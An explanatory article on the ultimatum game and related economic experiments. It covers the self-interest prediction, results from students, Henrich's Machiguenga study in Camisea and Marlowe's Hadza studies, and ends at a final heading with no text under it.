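# The ultimatum game in small-scale societies: the Machiguenga, the Hadza and the self-interest prediction

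## What is the ultimatum game, and what does self-interest predict?

The ultimatum game is an experiment in which two people divide a sum of money. One, the proposer, offers part of the sum to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Economists have studied the game since the early 1980s, mostly with university students, and it has become a standard tool for research on bargaining and fairness. From 1996 on, anthropologists ran it in small-scale societies, communities of foragers, herders or small farmers where people deal mostly with others they know. Offers and refusals varied far more there than among students.

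The game attracts so much attention because the assumption that people want as much money as they can get gives an exact prediction of how they will play, and most people play differently.

### The game with ten coins

Suppose the stake, meaning the whole sum to be divided, is ten coins. The proposer offers the responder any number of them from zero to ten. The responder, who knows the stake is ten, accepts or refuses. If the proposer offers three and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps seven and the responder gets three. If the responder refuses, the experimenter takes back all ten coins.

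Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe the usual conditions in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*: the players do not know who their partner is, they play once, and they collect real money at the end. In ordinary life, a trader who turns down an insulting price today may get a better one tomorrow, and a person who gives generously in front of the neighbours may gain from their good opinion. Players in the game have little to gain in either way, because they play only once and nobody but the experimenter knows who offered or refused what.

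The easiest way to work out what two purely self-interested players would do is to start with the responder, who moves last. If he is offered three coins, he can have three or none, so he takes the three. He would also accept two coins, or one, because he cares only about his own money and not about how much the proposer keeps. If the proposer knows this, she has no reason to offer more than one coin, so she offers one and keeps nine.

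A responder offered zero gets nothing whether he accepts or refuses, so self-interest does not settle what he does. If he is sure to accept, the proposer should offer nothing and keep all ten coins. Otherwise, offering one coin guarantees her nine, so offering nothing is better on average only if the chance that he accepts is greater than nine in ten. Self-interest therefore predicts an offer of one coin or none, and the smaller the coins, the less the difference matters. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2000) gives the example of $20 divided in whole dollars, where the proposer offers $1 and keeps $19.

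### Why "offer four, refuse less" is also an equilibrium

Game theorists call the one-coin outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a stricter version of an older idea, the Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans such that neither player could do better by changing plan while the other sticks to theirs. A plan has to cover every situation that could come up, so the responder's plan must contain an answer to all eleven possible offers, even the ones he never receives.

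Suppose the responder plans to refuse any offer under four coins and accept four or more, and the proposer plans to offer four. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. The proposer keeps six coins. If she offered five she would keep only five, and if she offered three the responder would refuse and she would get nothing. The responder receives four coins, and no other plan would get him more from a proposer who offers four.

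The same reasoning applies to numbers other than four. The game theorist Shmuel Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, and Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that any split of the stake can be an equilibrium outcome in this way. Even a plan to refuse anything less than all ten coins can be part of an equilibrium, since a proposer who faces it ends up with nothing whatever she offers.

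Backward reasoning rules out nearly all of these equilibria by checking how the responder would answer offers the proposer never makes. If he plans to refuse three coins but she offers four, that refusal doesn't affect what he receives, so it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. But if she did offer three, he would have to choose between three coins and none, and a self-interested man would take the three. His threat works only if she never tests it. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward, so each possible offer begins a subgame in which the responder accepts or refuses. Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires each player's plan to be in that player's interest in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Only plans in which the responder accepts every positive offer meet this requirement.

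Güth and Kocher also reach the same result another way. A responder who plans to refuse three coins can never earn more than if he planned to accept them and left the rest of his plan unchanged, and he earns less whenever the proposer offers three. A self-interested responder therefore won't choose that plan, and a proposer who expects this offers the minimum.

Zamir objects to calling this outcome "the prediction of game theory" because game theory has other solution concepts, and an equal split is also a Nash equilibrium. The point is fair, and it means the experiments can refute only the combination of two assumptions, that players care only about their own money and that they reason backward from the end.

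### One claim about responders, another about proposers

The self-interest prediction contains two claims that can fail separately. The first is that responders accept any positive offer. This assumes only that responders prefer more money to less, so a responder who understands the game and still refuses two coins out of ten contradicts the claim.

The other claim is that proposers offer as little as possible. This assumes both that the proposer wants money and that she believes the responder will accept a very small offer. Someone who offers five coins may be generous, or she may be purely self-interested and afraid that he will refuse two. We can't tell which from her offer alone. Güth and Kocher therefore find the popularity of equal splits less troublesome for game theory than refusals, which leave both players with less money than accepting would.

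The prediction about responders can also hold when the one about proposers fails. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, responders accepted almost every low offer, yet proposers gave far more than the minimum.

### The income-maximising offer

Once some responders refuse low offers, offering one coin is no longer the greedy thing to do. The income-maximising offer is the offer that earns a proposer the most on average, given how often responders refuse each amount. It takes only multiplication to find. Here is an invented group of responders playing for ten coins:

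| Offer | Responders who refuse | Proposer keeps if the responder accepts | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 35% | 7 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 10% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0% | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0% | 4 | 4.0 |

A proposer who cares only about money and knows this table offers four coins. In a group where nobody refuses a positive offer, the income-maximising offer is one coin, which matches the self-interest prediction.

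Researchers compare what proposers offer with the income-maximising offer. If the two are about equal, self-interest and a correct guess about responders are enough to explain the offers. If people offer much more, there must be another explanation, and generosity is only one possibility. Henrich and colleagues note that the calculation assumes a proposer who is neutral about risk. In the table, an offer of five leaves the proposer five coins for certain, while an offer of four leaves six coins nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. A cautious but entirely selfish person might well offer five.

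When groups are small, one responder's choice can also change the measure. In this example, offering four coins earns more on average than offering five only if fewer than one responder in six refuses four. With twenty responders, four is the better offer if three of them refuse it, but not if four do.

Zamir describes an experiment in which American students divided 1,000 points. Proposers offered 300 points fifteen times, and responders accepted four of those offers. Proposers kept 700 points each time a responder accepted, so an offer of 300 earned them about 187 points on average.

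### Four other tools

In the dictator game, one player divides the stake and the other cannot refuse, so fear of refusal cannot explain what the divider gives. Students give less than in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues put their usual average at 20 to 30 percent of the stake, though the most common gift is zero. From results like these, Zamir concludes that fear of refusal accounts for part of what proposers offer in the ultimatum game.

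The third-party punishment game is a dictator game with a third player who observes. He has some money and may spend part of it to reduce the first player's earnings. Since he gets nothing back, a self-interested third player spends nothing.

The public goods game is played in a group. Suppose four players have ten coins each and may put any number into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot by half and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone puts in everything, each ends with fifteen coins. But a player gets back less than four-tenths of a coin for each coin they put in, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. According to Henrich and colleagues, students who play once contribute 40 to 60 percent on average, with most giving everything or nothing.

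Students rarely make very low offers, so it is hard to observe responders refusing them. In the strategy method, the experimenter therefore asks each responder in advance what he would do with every possible offer, then applies his answer for the offer he actually receives. A shortcut is to ask only for the smallest amount he would accept, called the minimum acceptable offer. This assumes that anyone who accepts three coins also accepts four, five and so on, which is nearly always true of students, though Güth and Kocher note a few who refuse offers of more than half.

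### What students did before 1996

The first ultimatum experiment came about partly by chance. In September 1977, Werner Güth had just become a professor in Cologne, and two colleagues who wanted game theorists and psychologists to work together were funding experiments. Güth received 1,000 German marks. Psychologists had already seen people share rewards fairly when they could have kept them, and Güth wanted to know whether such fairness would survive in the simplest bargaining situation he could think of.

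Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, and the economist Armin Falk gives the main numbers in a set of lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Twenty-one pairs played for stakes of 4 to 10 marks. Every proposer offered more than one mark, seven of the 21 offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37 percent. When the players returned a week later, only two proposers offered half and the average fell to 32 percent. With experience, the proposers had moved a little towards the self-interest prediction, but responders refused five of the 21 offers, so almost a quarter of the proposers got nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze concluded that "subjects often rely on what they consider a fair or justified result" (quoted in Zamir).

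Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton defended backward reasoning in 1985 with a two-round game, in which a responder who refused could make a counter-offer over a stake a quarter as large. They found that backward reasoning predicted behaviour fairly well once people had a little practice, and they treated the one-round ultimatum game as a special case. Güth and Reinhard Tietz then tried second-round stakes of one-tenth and nine-tenths of the original. In both versions, backward reasoning predicts that one player gets only a tenth of the original stake, but according to Güth and Kocher, no pair ever reached that outcome.

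Another worry was that German students might not be typical. In 1991 Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir published *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*. Their students played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In Henrich's later tabulation of the first round, the average offer was 45 percent in both Pittsburgh and Tokyo and 36 percent in Jerusalem. Half was the most common offer in all three cities. Responders refused 22 percent of offers in Pittsburgh, 24 percent in Tokyo and 33 percent in Jerusalem. By the tenth round the most common offer was half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, 40 percent in Jerusalem, and either 40 or 45 percent in Tokyo. Zamir reports that in every city the most common offer, or one of them where there was a tie, was also the one that earned proposers the most, so proposers seem to have learnt what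 responders would accept.

The same team ran a variant in which nine proposers competed for a single responder. With this competition, self-interest predicts the opposite extreme, in which the responder collects the entire stake, and this happened in all four countries. Students could evidently reach a very lopsided result, but they did not do so in the two-person game.

American students may refuse low offers in a ten-dollar game because they have little to lose. Lisa Cameron tested this in 1994 at a university in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where her research budget went further, and published the results in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999). Her students played one round for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50, and a second for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. The largest stake was roughly three times what a participant spent in a month. Proposers hardly reacted to the higher stakes, with average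 second-round offers of 40, 45 and 42 percent. Responders were somewhat more willing to accept a given percentage when the stakes were high, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. One responder refused 41,000 rupiah, about a month's spending for him. When a group played for imaginary money, responders rejected around half of all offers, far more than when the money was real.

Her result held for about a decade, but later work showed that it had a limit. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) reports an experiment that drew out many low offers and used much larger sums than earlier ones. Refusals became rarer as the stakes rose, and were close to zero at the highest stakes. So people will accept low offers if the sum is large enough, but most experimenters can't afford sums that large.

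In the 1990s, the results of the ultimatum game seemed settled. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, a review of the field, judged them quite robust to changes in the stakes and in the players' nationality. Henrich summarizes the typical pattern as an average offer of 40 to 50 percent, a most common offer of half, and frequent rejection of offers below 20 percent. Jerusalem's 36 percent does not fit this pattern, and Roth's team had attributed the differences between their cities to culture, but these differences were small enough for most readers to overlook.

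Many economists concluded that people have an innate sense of fairness, or an innate taste for punishing those who violate it, and began to write models on that basis. Even the student data gave some reason for caution. When experimenters auctioned the two roles, or gave the proposer's role to whoever did better in a quiz, equal splits became much less common. Güth and Kocher think that players share equally partly because the money is a windfall and neither player has done anything to deserve more of it.

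The larger gap was that nearly all the subjects, from Cologne to Yogyakarta, were university students. Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan later coined the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies that supply most experimental subjects. Tokyo and Yogyakarta are not Western, and Indonesia in 1994 was far from rich, but their students were still educated young people who lived in cities and bought their food with money. Agreement among such groups is therefore weak evidence about how humans in general play the game.

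## What did the Machiguenga do, and which part of the prediction failed?

In 1996 Henrich ran the ultimatum game in Camisea, a village in the southeastern Peruvian Amazon. The villagers are Machiguenga, who live mainly by gardening, fishing and hunting. They were the first people outside an industrialised society to play the game, and they played it differently from any group of students.

### Life in Camisea

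The Machiguenga traditionally lived as single families or in hamlets of a few related families, and moved every few years. They grew manioc, a starchy root, in plots cleared from the forest. In the thirty years before the experiment, missionaries, traders and government schools drew most of them into villages. The village of Camisea had 260 people, about 70 of them adults, in 36 households and roughly 12 extended families. Many farmers had begun to grow coffee and cocoa for sale, and some worked temporarily for logging or oil companies, because they wanted machetes, steel axes, salt and sugar.

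Henrich still describes the Machiguenga as a family-level society. Each family could produce its own food and clothing and did not depend on other families or on any institution. The nearest towns were at least eight hours away by river, and people almost never dealt with strangers. In the wet season, when the school closed, many families left the village for gardens two or three hours away. Henrich and colleagues report that until recently the Machiguenga did not have personal names, presumably because they had little reason to talk about anyone outside their kin.

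The villagers did very little together. Henrich and Smith (2004), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, recall that the community president would blow a horn to call people to meetings, but usually nobody came. When the village needed a new schoolhouse, most of the men avoided the work despite their leaders' pleas.

People do cooperate to fish with barbasco, a root whose poison stuns the fish. It takes many people to dam the stream and release the poison at the right moment. Once the fish float up, though, each family grabs as many as it can, and nobody evens out the catch. The anthropologist Allen Johnson watched one attempt fail because the people with the poison did not wait for the dam. In such cases, according to Henrich and Smith, nobody shouts at the culprits or seems to resent them much. Families that quarrel tend to move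 away into the forest.

### Twenty soles and forty-two players

Henrich gathered twelve men aged 18 to 30 to play "a fun game for money". He explained the rules in Spanish from a script that called the proposer the "first person" and the responder the "second person". Spanish is a second language for the Machiguenga, so a bilingual schoolteacher explained the game again in their own language and showed everyone the money. Each man then came alone into the hut where Henrich was staying and heard the rules a third time.

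Players had to answer at least two practice questions correctly before they could play, and many needed a lot of examples first. They learned their roles and saw the stake only after that. The stake was a pile of 20 soles, worth about eight dollars, or 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies.

The next day Henrich began testing thirty more players, picked at random from his census of the village. Most had already heard about the game and were keen to play. He usually visited them at home, explained the rules in private and asked the same kind of test questions. He left out several people who still could not answer after more than half an hour, but he does not say how many.

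Players knew only that their partner was someone else from Camisea. Henrich made the first five players proposers to stop them from guessing who their partners were, then assigned roles at random. Each responder received an offer drawn at random from those not yet answered. The 21 pairs comprised 28 men and 14 women.

### What they offered and what they accepted

Proposers offered 26 percent of the stake on average, or about five soles. The most common offer was 15 percent (three soles, or roughly a third of a day's pay). The next most common was 25 percent, and these two amounts made up about seven in ten offers. Nobody offered more than half. Ten of the 21 offers were below 20 percent, a range that students often refuse, but responders refused only one of these and accepted all the higher offers.

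The table compares these results with those of a control group of students that Henrich recruited at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and those of the Jerusalem students in the first round of the 1991 four-city experiment. The Jerusalem group had the lowest average offer of all the student groups he tabulated.

| | Machiguenga | UCLA | Jerusalem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 | 15 | 30 |
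| Stake | 20 soles | $160 | $10 |
| Average offer | 26% | 48% | 36% |
| Most common offer | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Offers below 20% | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Refusals of those offers | 1 | none to refuse | 5 |
| All refusals | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Twenty-one offers is a small sample, but most student experiments of the time were hardly larger. Given how widely the offers varied, the true average for people like these players is probably between about 20 and 32 percent. Even the top of that range is far below the UCLA figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the low offers.

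The evidence on refusals is thinner because it rests on ten low offers. Even if Machiguenga responders refused four low offers in ten, a sample of ten would occasionally contain just one refusal. The contrast with students still holds. Jerusalem responders refused five of seven offers below 20 percent, and responders in Cameron's low-stakes game in Yogyakarta refused nine of fifteen. Henrich and Smith calculate that differences this large would rarely arise by chance. But ten offers are too few to support the stronger claim, common in retellings, that the Machiguenga will accept anything.

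### The control in Los Angeles

The game in Camisea differed from a normal laboratory experiment in many ways, including its large stake, players who all lived in one small community, and an experimenter they knew. Any of these might have lowered the offers, so Henrich repeated the game with graduate students in the UCLA anthropology department, which also had about 70 adults. He set the stake at $160 because that was about 2.3 days' pay for a graduate student working as a "reader" at $9 to $10 an hour. He translated the same script into English, used the same examples and test questions, and explained the game to each student individually. The average ages of the two groups were nearly the same, at 25.7 and 26.3 years.

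The students offered 48 percent on average, and nearly all offered half or close to it. This makes it unlikely that the size of the stake, the script or the small size of the community caused the low offers in Camisea. Henrich ran both games himself, so it is also less likely that his face or tone of voice prompted people to offer little. He knew the players in both places and would meet them again, which, if anything, should have made them more generous. The Machiguenga arguably had more reason to look good to him, since he was a rich visitor with useful things to give away, but they offered about half as much as the students.

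Henrich could not make the Los Angeles and Camisea experiments identical. In Los Angeles he worked alone and in English, while in Camisea a teacher stood beside him and translated. It is unclear how the players saw this teacher, whom Henrich described in 2000 as an educated Machiguenga and Henrich and Smith described in 2004 as a mestizo. Henrich also grants that the two groups saw Henrich himself differently.

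The UCLA students may have been unusual too. Henrich and Smith suspect that people who choose anthropology care more about economic equality than the average American student. But they also cite a $100 game in which employees of a Kansas City publishing company played much as the students did, offering 46.5 percent on average.

A larger gap in the control is that it compares only proposers. No UCLA student offered less than 20 percent, so no UCLA responder had to decide whether to reject such an offer. The comparison of responders therefore depends on the students in Jerusalem and Yogyakarta, who played for different stakes under different instructions, and on what the UCLA students said they would have done. The control also can't show which feature of life in Camisea produced the low offers, because language, schooling, experience with money and village life all differed at once.

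### Bad luck, not an insult

When Henrich talked to the Machiguenga players afterwards, they found it hard to explain why they accepted low offers, but several told him they would always take any money, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to feel unlucky to be responders rather than cheated.

Most UCLA students, by contrast, said they would refuse an offer below about 25 percent because it was unfair, and a few said they would refuse anything below half. Some proposers had evidently taken this into account. They had thought of offering less than half and expected most people to accept, but worried that some might refuse and wanted to be sure of their $80. Henrich and Smith report that 60 percent of the UCLA proposers mentioned fairness as a reason for their offer, about 53 percent mentioned fear of refusal, and a third mentioned both.

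Only four of the 21 Machiguenga proposers mentioned fairness. The few who had offered half said an even split was "fair". When Henrich asked them whether other Machiguenga would have accepted less, they said "Yes, for sure."

That answer removes the usual selfish explanation for an equal split. A UCLA student who offers half may be protecting her $80 from a rejection, but a Machiguenga who offers half while certain that a smaller offer would be accepted is giving money away, if he has described his expectations honestly.

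### Which part of the prediction failed

In Camisea, the prediction about responders nearly held. Twenty of 21 accepted, including nine of the ten who received less than a fifth of the money. They said that some money is better than none, which is much the same reasoning the self-interest prediction assumes. Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Jerusalem had refused far more often, even though their offers were higher on average.

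The prediction about proposers failed. If almost everyone accepts three soles, and proposers know it, a self-interested proposer should offer one or two. Instead, proposers typically offered three or five soles, and a few offered ten.

It is harder to judge how generous these offers were. Henrich thinks that 15 percent seemed "quite fair" to most Machiguenga, so perhaps proposers were following a local idea of a decent share. But a selfish proposer who was sure that three soles would be accepted, and unsure about one, might also have offered three. One refusal among ten low offers is too little evidence to identify the most profitable offer exactly, though Henrich and colleagues later estimated it for several societies at once. A dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, would have helped, but Henrich did not run one in Camisea.

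The Machiguenga came closer to textbook self-interest than the students did, as both proposers and responders. The result was therefore a problem mainly for models that had replaced self-interest with an innate sense of fairness. Those models can fit the results from Pittsburgh and Tokyo, but they have trouble explaining a village where most people think three soles out of twenty is a reasonable offer and hardly anyone will give up money to punish it. Henrich's conclusion challenged the assumption that humans everywhere make economic decisions in the same way.

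Popular accounts often miss the distinction. Pacific Standard's *We Aren't the World* keeps it, presenting the result as a challenge to universality and quoting Henrich's remark that the Machiguenga thought it "ridiculous" to reject "an offer of free money". A 2020 New Statesman profile of Henrich says that the majority of the Machiguenga gave away 15 percent and wondered why anyone would feel obliged to give a stranger anything. But 15 percent was only the most common offer, and people who saw no reason to give would not have offered a quarter of the money on average. A flyingpenguin blog post, *New Research Suggests Game Theory Has Been Wrong All Along*, treats the Machiguenga as further evidence against game theory, which is close to backwards, at least for the responders, who did almost exactly what game theorists had predicted.

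### A common pot of soles

The Machiguenga also played a version of the public goods game, which Natalie Smith ran with Henrich's help. Four people sat around a pile of 20 soles, and each could take up to five. The experimenters then increased whatever remained by half and shared it equally among the four. As in the usual version, a self-interested player keeps as much as possible, here by taking all five soles.

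Players wrote the amount they wanted on a slip of paper and received their money in an envelope. Henrich and Smith ran nearly the same game with 64 American students for a pot of $80. The 21 Machiguenga took 77 percent of the most they could take, while the Americans took 57 percent. Henrich and colleagues report average contributions of 22 percent for the Machiguenga and 43 percent for the Americans.

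They label all 64 Americans as Michigan students and call the procedures identical, but 24 of the students were from UCLA, where Henrich was absent and players could choose amounts in steps of $1 rather than $4. These differences probably matter little, because the two groups of students behaved almost identically, and Henrich and Smith reached the same conclusions when they compared the Machiguenga with the Michigan students alone.

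Complete free riders were about equally common in the two groups, as 38 percent of the Machiguenga and 33 percent of the Americans took everything they could. But 26 percent of the Americans left all their money in the pot, and none of the Machiguenga did. The gap between the averages therefore came largely from the lack of full cooperators in Camisea. Self-interest doesn't fully describe the Machiguenga here either, since 62 percent of them left at least something for the group.

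Smith then ran a surprise second round in which 15 of the players had to announce to the group what they had taken. They took 80 percent, even though announcing it in a village where everyone knows everyone might have shamed them into taking less. Henrich and Smith suggest that the Machiguenga had no shared rule about fair shares in a group, and so had nothing to be ashamed of, and that few of them wanted to punish anyone. Both ideas fit what they had seen of the schoolhouse and the fishing.

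When asked to explain their choices, most Machiguenga players said they took the amount they wanted. The Americans had far more to say, and 38 percent of them used "greed," "selfishness" or a similar word. These were often people who had taken a lot and felt bad about it.

### Cash crops and missionaries

Both publications look to contact with the outside world to explain why some Machiguenga offered much more than others in the ultimatum game. Henrich reports that the proposers who offered half had all dealt more with Westerners, especially evangelical missionaries from North America. He suggests that they may have picked up a Western idea of fairness. This is plausible, but it rests on only a few people, and he gives no measure of how much contact each proposer had.

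Henrich and Smith later looked at this more systematically, using the land a household planted with cash crops as a rough measure of its involvement in the market. They had this figure for 19 of the 21 proposers. Those with more of this land offered more, with a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After they allowed for age, sex and experience of wage work, the estimated link fell only slightly, to 0.43, but was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Among the 15 men in this group it was 0.46, again not statistically significant by the usual standard. The sample is too small to tell whether there is a real, moderate link or the pattern arose by chance.

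Even if the link between cash cropping and larger offers is real, it may arise because people with cash crops have more cash and feel able to give more away. Henrich and Smith prefer the explanation that cash croppers have had more chances to learn other people's norms, because they also speak better Spanish, trade more with outsiders, spend more time in towns and know the missionaries better.

Two of the study's findings complicate the idea that contact with outsiders teaches fairness. Men who had worked for wages had also dealt with outsiders, yet wage work had no clear relation to offers. In the public goods game, the three men with the most outside contact all took the maximum and explained that they had hoped the others would take little. If contact does teach fairness, it may teach only a narrow rule, such as splitting money evenly between two people, and leave people willing to free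 ride in a group.

### One village

Forty-two of Camisea's about 70 adults took part, so the results probably describe the village well, with some tilt towards young men and people who could follow the rules. It is less clear how well they describe the Machiguenga in general, because other villages may have had more or fewer missionaries, or an easier trip to town. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who live in a similar way, Henrich and colleagues later found that the best predictor of a person's offer was the person's village.

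Camisea could also be compared only with students. Its unusual results could mean that fairness varies widely across human societies, or only that this one village was unusual. In 2000, Henrich made his conclusion depend on whether the results could "stand the test of scrutiny" and be repeated elsewhere.

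## What did the Hadza do in 1998, 2002 and 2019?

In 1998 the anthropologist Frank Marlowe played the ultimatum game with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Although the Hadza share food with their neighbours every day, they made low offers, as the Machiguenga had, and refused many of the low offers they received. Marlowe repeated the experiment in 2002 with a different procedure and an extra game. In 2019 another team tried a game in which players could take food from each other as well as give it.

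### Life in camp

Marlowe, in *Better to Receive Than to Give*, puts the Hadza population at about a thousand. Their camps average 29 people and move four to ten times a year. The camps grow in the dry season because there are only a few permanent waterholes, and the Hadza say people bicker more in big camps. When the rains come, the camps split up again. People also move between camps whenever they like, so anyone who dislikes being bossed about can leave. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), who compare four African hunter-gatherer groups in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, add that people who move this often can own only what they can carry.

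Hadza women dig tubers and pick berries in groups of three to eight, while men usually hunt alone with bows and collect honey. allAfrica's *Hunter-Gatherer Societies Are Often Put On a Pedestal As Paragons of Equality* (2026), an essay by two anthropologists, describes what happens when a hunter kills a kudu, a large antelope. He hides the carcass under dry grass to keep hyenas away and goes home for help. Everybody hurries to the kill, cuts it up, carries the meat back and divides it again, then shares it once more after cooking. Some people from other camps walk over to claim a portion.

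Accounts differ on how evenly the meat is shared. Marlowe writes that each household gets a fairly equal share of any medium-sized or large animal. According to the allAfrica essay, the hunter's family keeps half on a good day and sometimes much less. In both accounts, certain cuts are only for older or adult men.

The Hadza share widely, but they share most evenly when everyone can see the food. A man cannot hide a kudu, but Marlowe reports that men sometimes hide honey and take it to their own households. *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping* cites food records showing that men direct what they bring in to their wives, their children and relatives in other households.

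### Fifty-five offers in 1998

In 1998, 55 Hadza pairs played the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 33 percent of the stake on average, and the most common offer was 20 percent. Responders refused nine of the 21 offers of 20 percent or less and four of the 34 higher offers.

Responders in Camisea had refused only one of ten offers below 20 percent, while the Hadza refused nine of 21 low offers. Both groups made low offers, but only the Hadza seemed willing to lose money by refusing them. Both samples are small, so the gap could be partly luck, but it was the first sign that small-scale societies could differ from one another as much as they differed from students.

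Marlowe also ran a dictator game with 43 pairs, which Henrich had not done in Camisea. The average gift was 20 percent and the most common was 10 percent. Hadza proposers offered 13 percentage points more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse, so part of that offer was probably meant to avoid refusal. Marlowe's *What Explains Hadza Food Sharing?* (2004) reports that the Hadza were less willing to share in these games than people in complex societies.

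Offers also varied with camp size. Henrich and colleagues report an average offer of 40 percent in the biggest camp and 27 percent in the small ones. Hadza proposers in the biggest camp offered more on average than students in Jerusalem had.

### Ten coins in a Land Rover

Marlowe went back in 2002 as part of the second round of the cross-cultural project, in which every fieldworker followed the same basic protocol. The 111 people who played had an average age of 36 and 1.2 years of schooling. Most found numbers difficult, so Marlowe laid out the stake as ten 200-shilling coins that players could move. The 2,000 shillings was about a day's wage in Tanzania, though Marlowe notes that a day's wage means little to the Hadza.

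The camps had no buildings, so Marlowe held the games in his Land Rover with the windows covered. He sat inside with one player at a time, explained the rules and ran practice trials. He did not instruct the players as a group because he did not want one person's remarks to influence the others. Players could hide their choices from their campmates but not from Marlowe, who had known the Hadza for years. If his presence had any effect, it probably made people more generous.

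Thirty-one pairs played both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, and each person kept the same role in both.

| | Dictator, 1998 | Dictator, 2002 | Ultimatum, 1998 | Ultimatum, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 43 | 31 | 55 | 31 |
| Average offer | 20% | 26% | 33% | 26% |
| Most common offer | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Offers refused | – | – | 24% | 65% |

Marlowe regards the average offers in 1998 and 2002 as much the same. Ultimatum offers did fall by seven points, which is close to the largest drop that chance would be likely to produce in samples this small. Refusals changed far more, and in 2002 responders turned down about 20 of the 31 offers.

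The refusal rate rose from 24 percent in 1998 to 65 percent in 2002 partly because the offers were lower, but Marlowe suspects that a change in procedure also contributed. In 1998 each responder answered one real offer. In 2002 Marlowe used the strategy method, and responders seemed readier to refuse a hypothetical offer than a real one. This is plausible, since a responder who says he would refuse three coins loses nothing if that offer never comes. The rise is therefore not good evidence that Hadza attitudes changed, and 65 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often Hadza would refuse real money.

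Hadza proposers gave 26 percent on average in both the dictator game, where the other player could not refuse, and the ultimatum game, where a refusal left both players with nothing. The threat of refusal raised the most common offer from nothing to one coin but did not raise the average. Either proposers did not foresee how often responders would refuse, or they foresaw it and took the risk.

### Was one coin the best offer?

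Marlowe believes the Hadza played sensibly. He writes that their most common offer, one coin, was also the income-maximising offer. But in the same chapter he reports that 77 percent of responders rejected offers of 10 percent or less, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

If 77 percent of responders refused one coin, a proposer who offered it would keep nine coins 23 times in a hundred and otherwise get nothing, averaging about two coins, or 21 percent of the stake. An offer of five coins would earn more if at least 42 percent of responders accepted it, so one coin could be the best offer only if nearly six responders in ten would have refused half the money.

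The overall refusal rate makes this even less likely. If responders refused 77 percent of the lowest offers and 65 percent of all offers, they must have accepted more than 35 percent of offers above one coin. At a 35 percent acceptance rate, a proposer would earn an average of 2.8 coins by offering two and about 2.5 by offering three. Offering one coin earned about two on average. This is not conclusive, because 35 percent is an average over all the larger offers, and responders may have accepted two coins less often than five.

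The 77 percent may mainly reflect refusals of a zero offer, which the strategy method includes and which a responder loses nothing by refusing. If far fewer people refused one coin, it might well have been the most profitable offer. But Marlowe gives a single percentage for "10 percent or less", so his text can't settle the question. This matters because his claim that the Hadza "come pretty close to the expectations of rational choice theory", apart from their refusals, relies on proposers having found the most profitable offer.

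Whenever a responder refused an offer, Marlowe kept the 2,000 shillings. As a result, he kept about two-thirds of the money in the ultimatum game. He points out that the camps would have earned much more if proposers had offered more or responders had refused less often.

### Bigger camps, bigger demands

In 1998, camp population was the only variable that predicted offers. In 2002 it did not predict offers, but it did predict the minimum offer responders would accept. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the camps typically differed in size) in camp population went with a minimum about 14 points higher.

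Marlowe's explanation is that larger camps have more people who bring in little food and ask others to share, and that these people ask more persistently. This makes it harder to keep food to oneself, so people in large camps may get used to giving and expecting more.

The 2002 results support only half of this. If responders in large camps hold out for more, proposers there should offer more, but they didn't. Marlowe admits that this makes the argument difficult, and suggests that his camps may not have differed enough in size. The camp sizes support this, since five of the six had between 20 and 29 people and the other had 76. An apparent effect of size may therefore just be a difference between the largest camp and the rest. When he combined the two years, offers were higher in larger camps, with correlations of about 0.33 in both games, so camp size would account for roughly a tenth of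 the variation in proposers' offers.

Camp size is also confounded with season. Camps are large in the dry season, when people gather around the same water, so proposers in large and small camps may differ in season as well as in number of neighbours.

Other evidence suggests that the camp matters for reasons besides its size. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports experiments in which Hadza players received straws filled with honey and could put some into a common pot. As people moved from camp to camp, their contributions followed the habits of the group they were living with rather than a fixed personal level of generosity. If so, it may be a mistake to ask how generous a particular Hadza person is, and the average for "the Hadza" depends on which camps the experimenter visited.

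In 2002, the best predictor of a proposer's offer was whether they were the head of a household. Household heads gave more in all three games, and Marlowe wonders whether their habit of feeding a spouse and children influences how they play. In the ultimatum game, age, marital status and being a household head together explained 45 percent of the variation in offers, which is high for this kind of model, but the sample was only 31 people.

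### Marlowe's case against strong reciprocity

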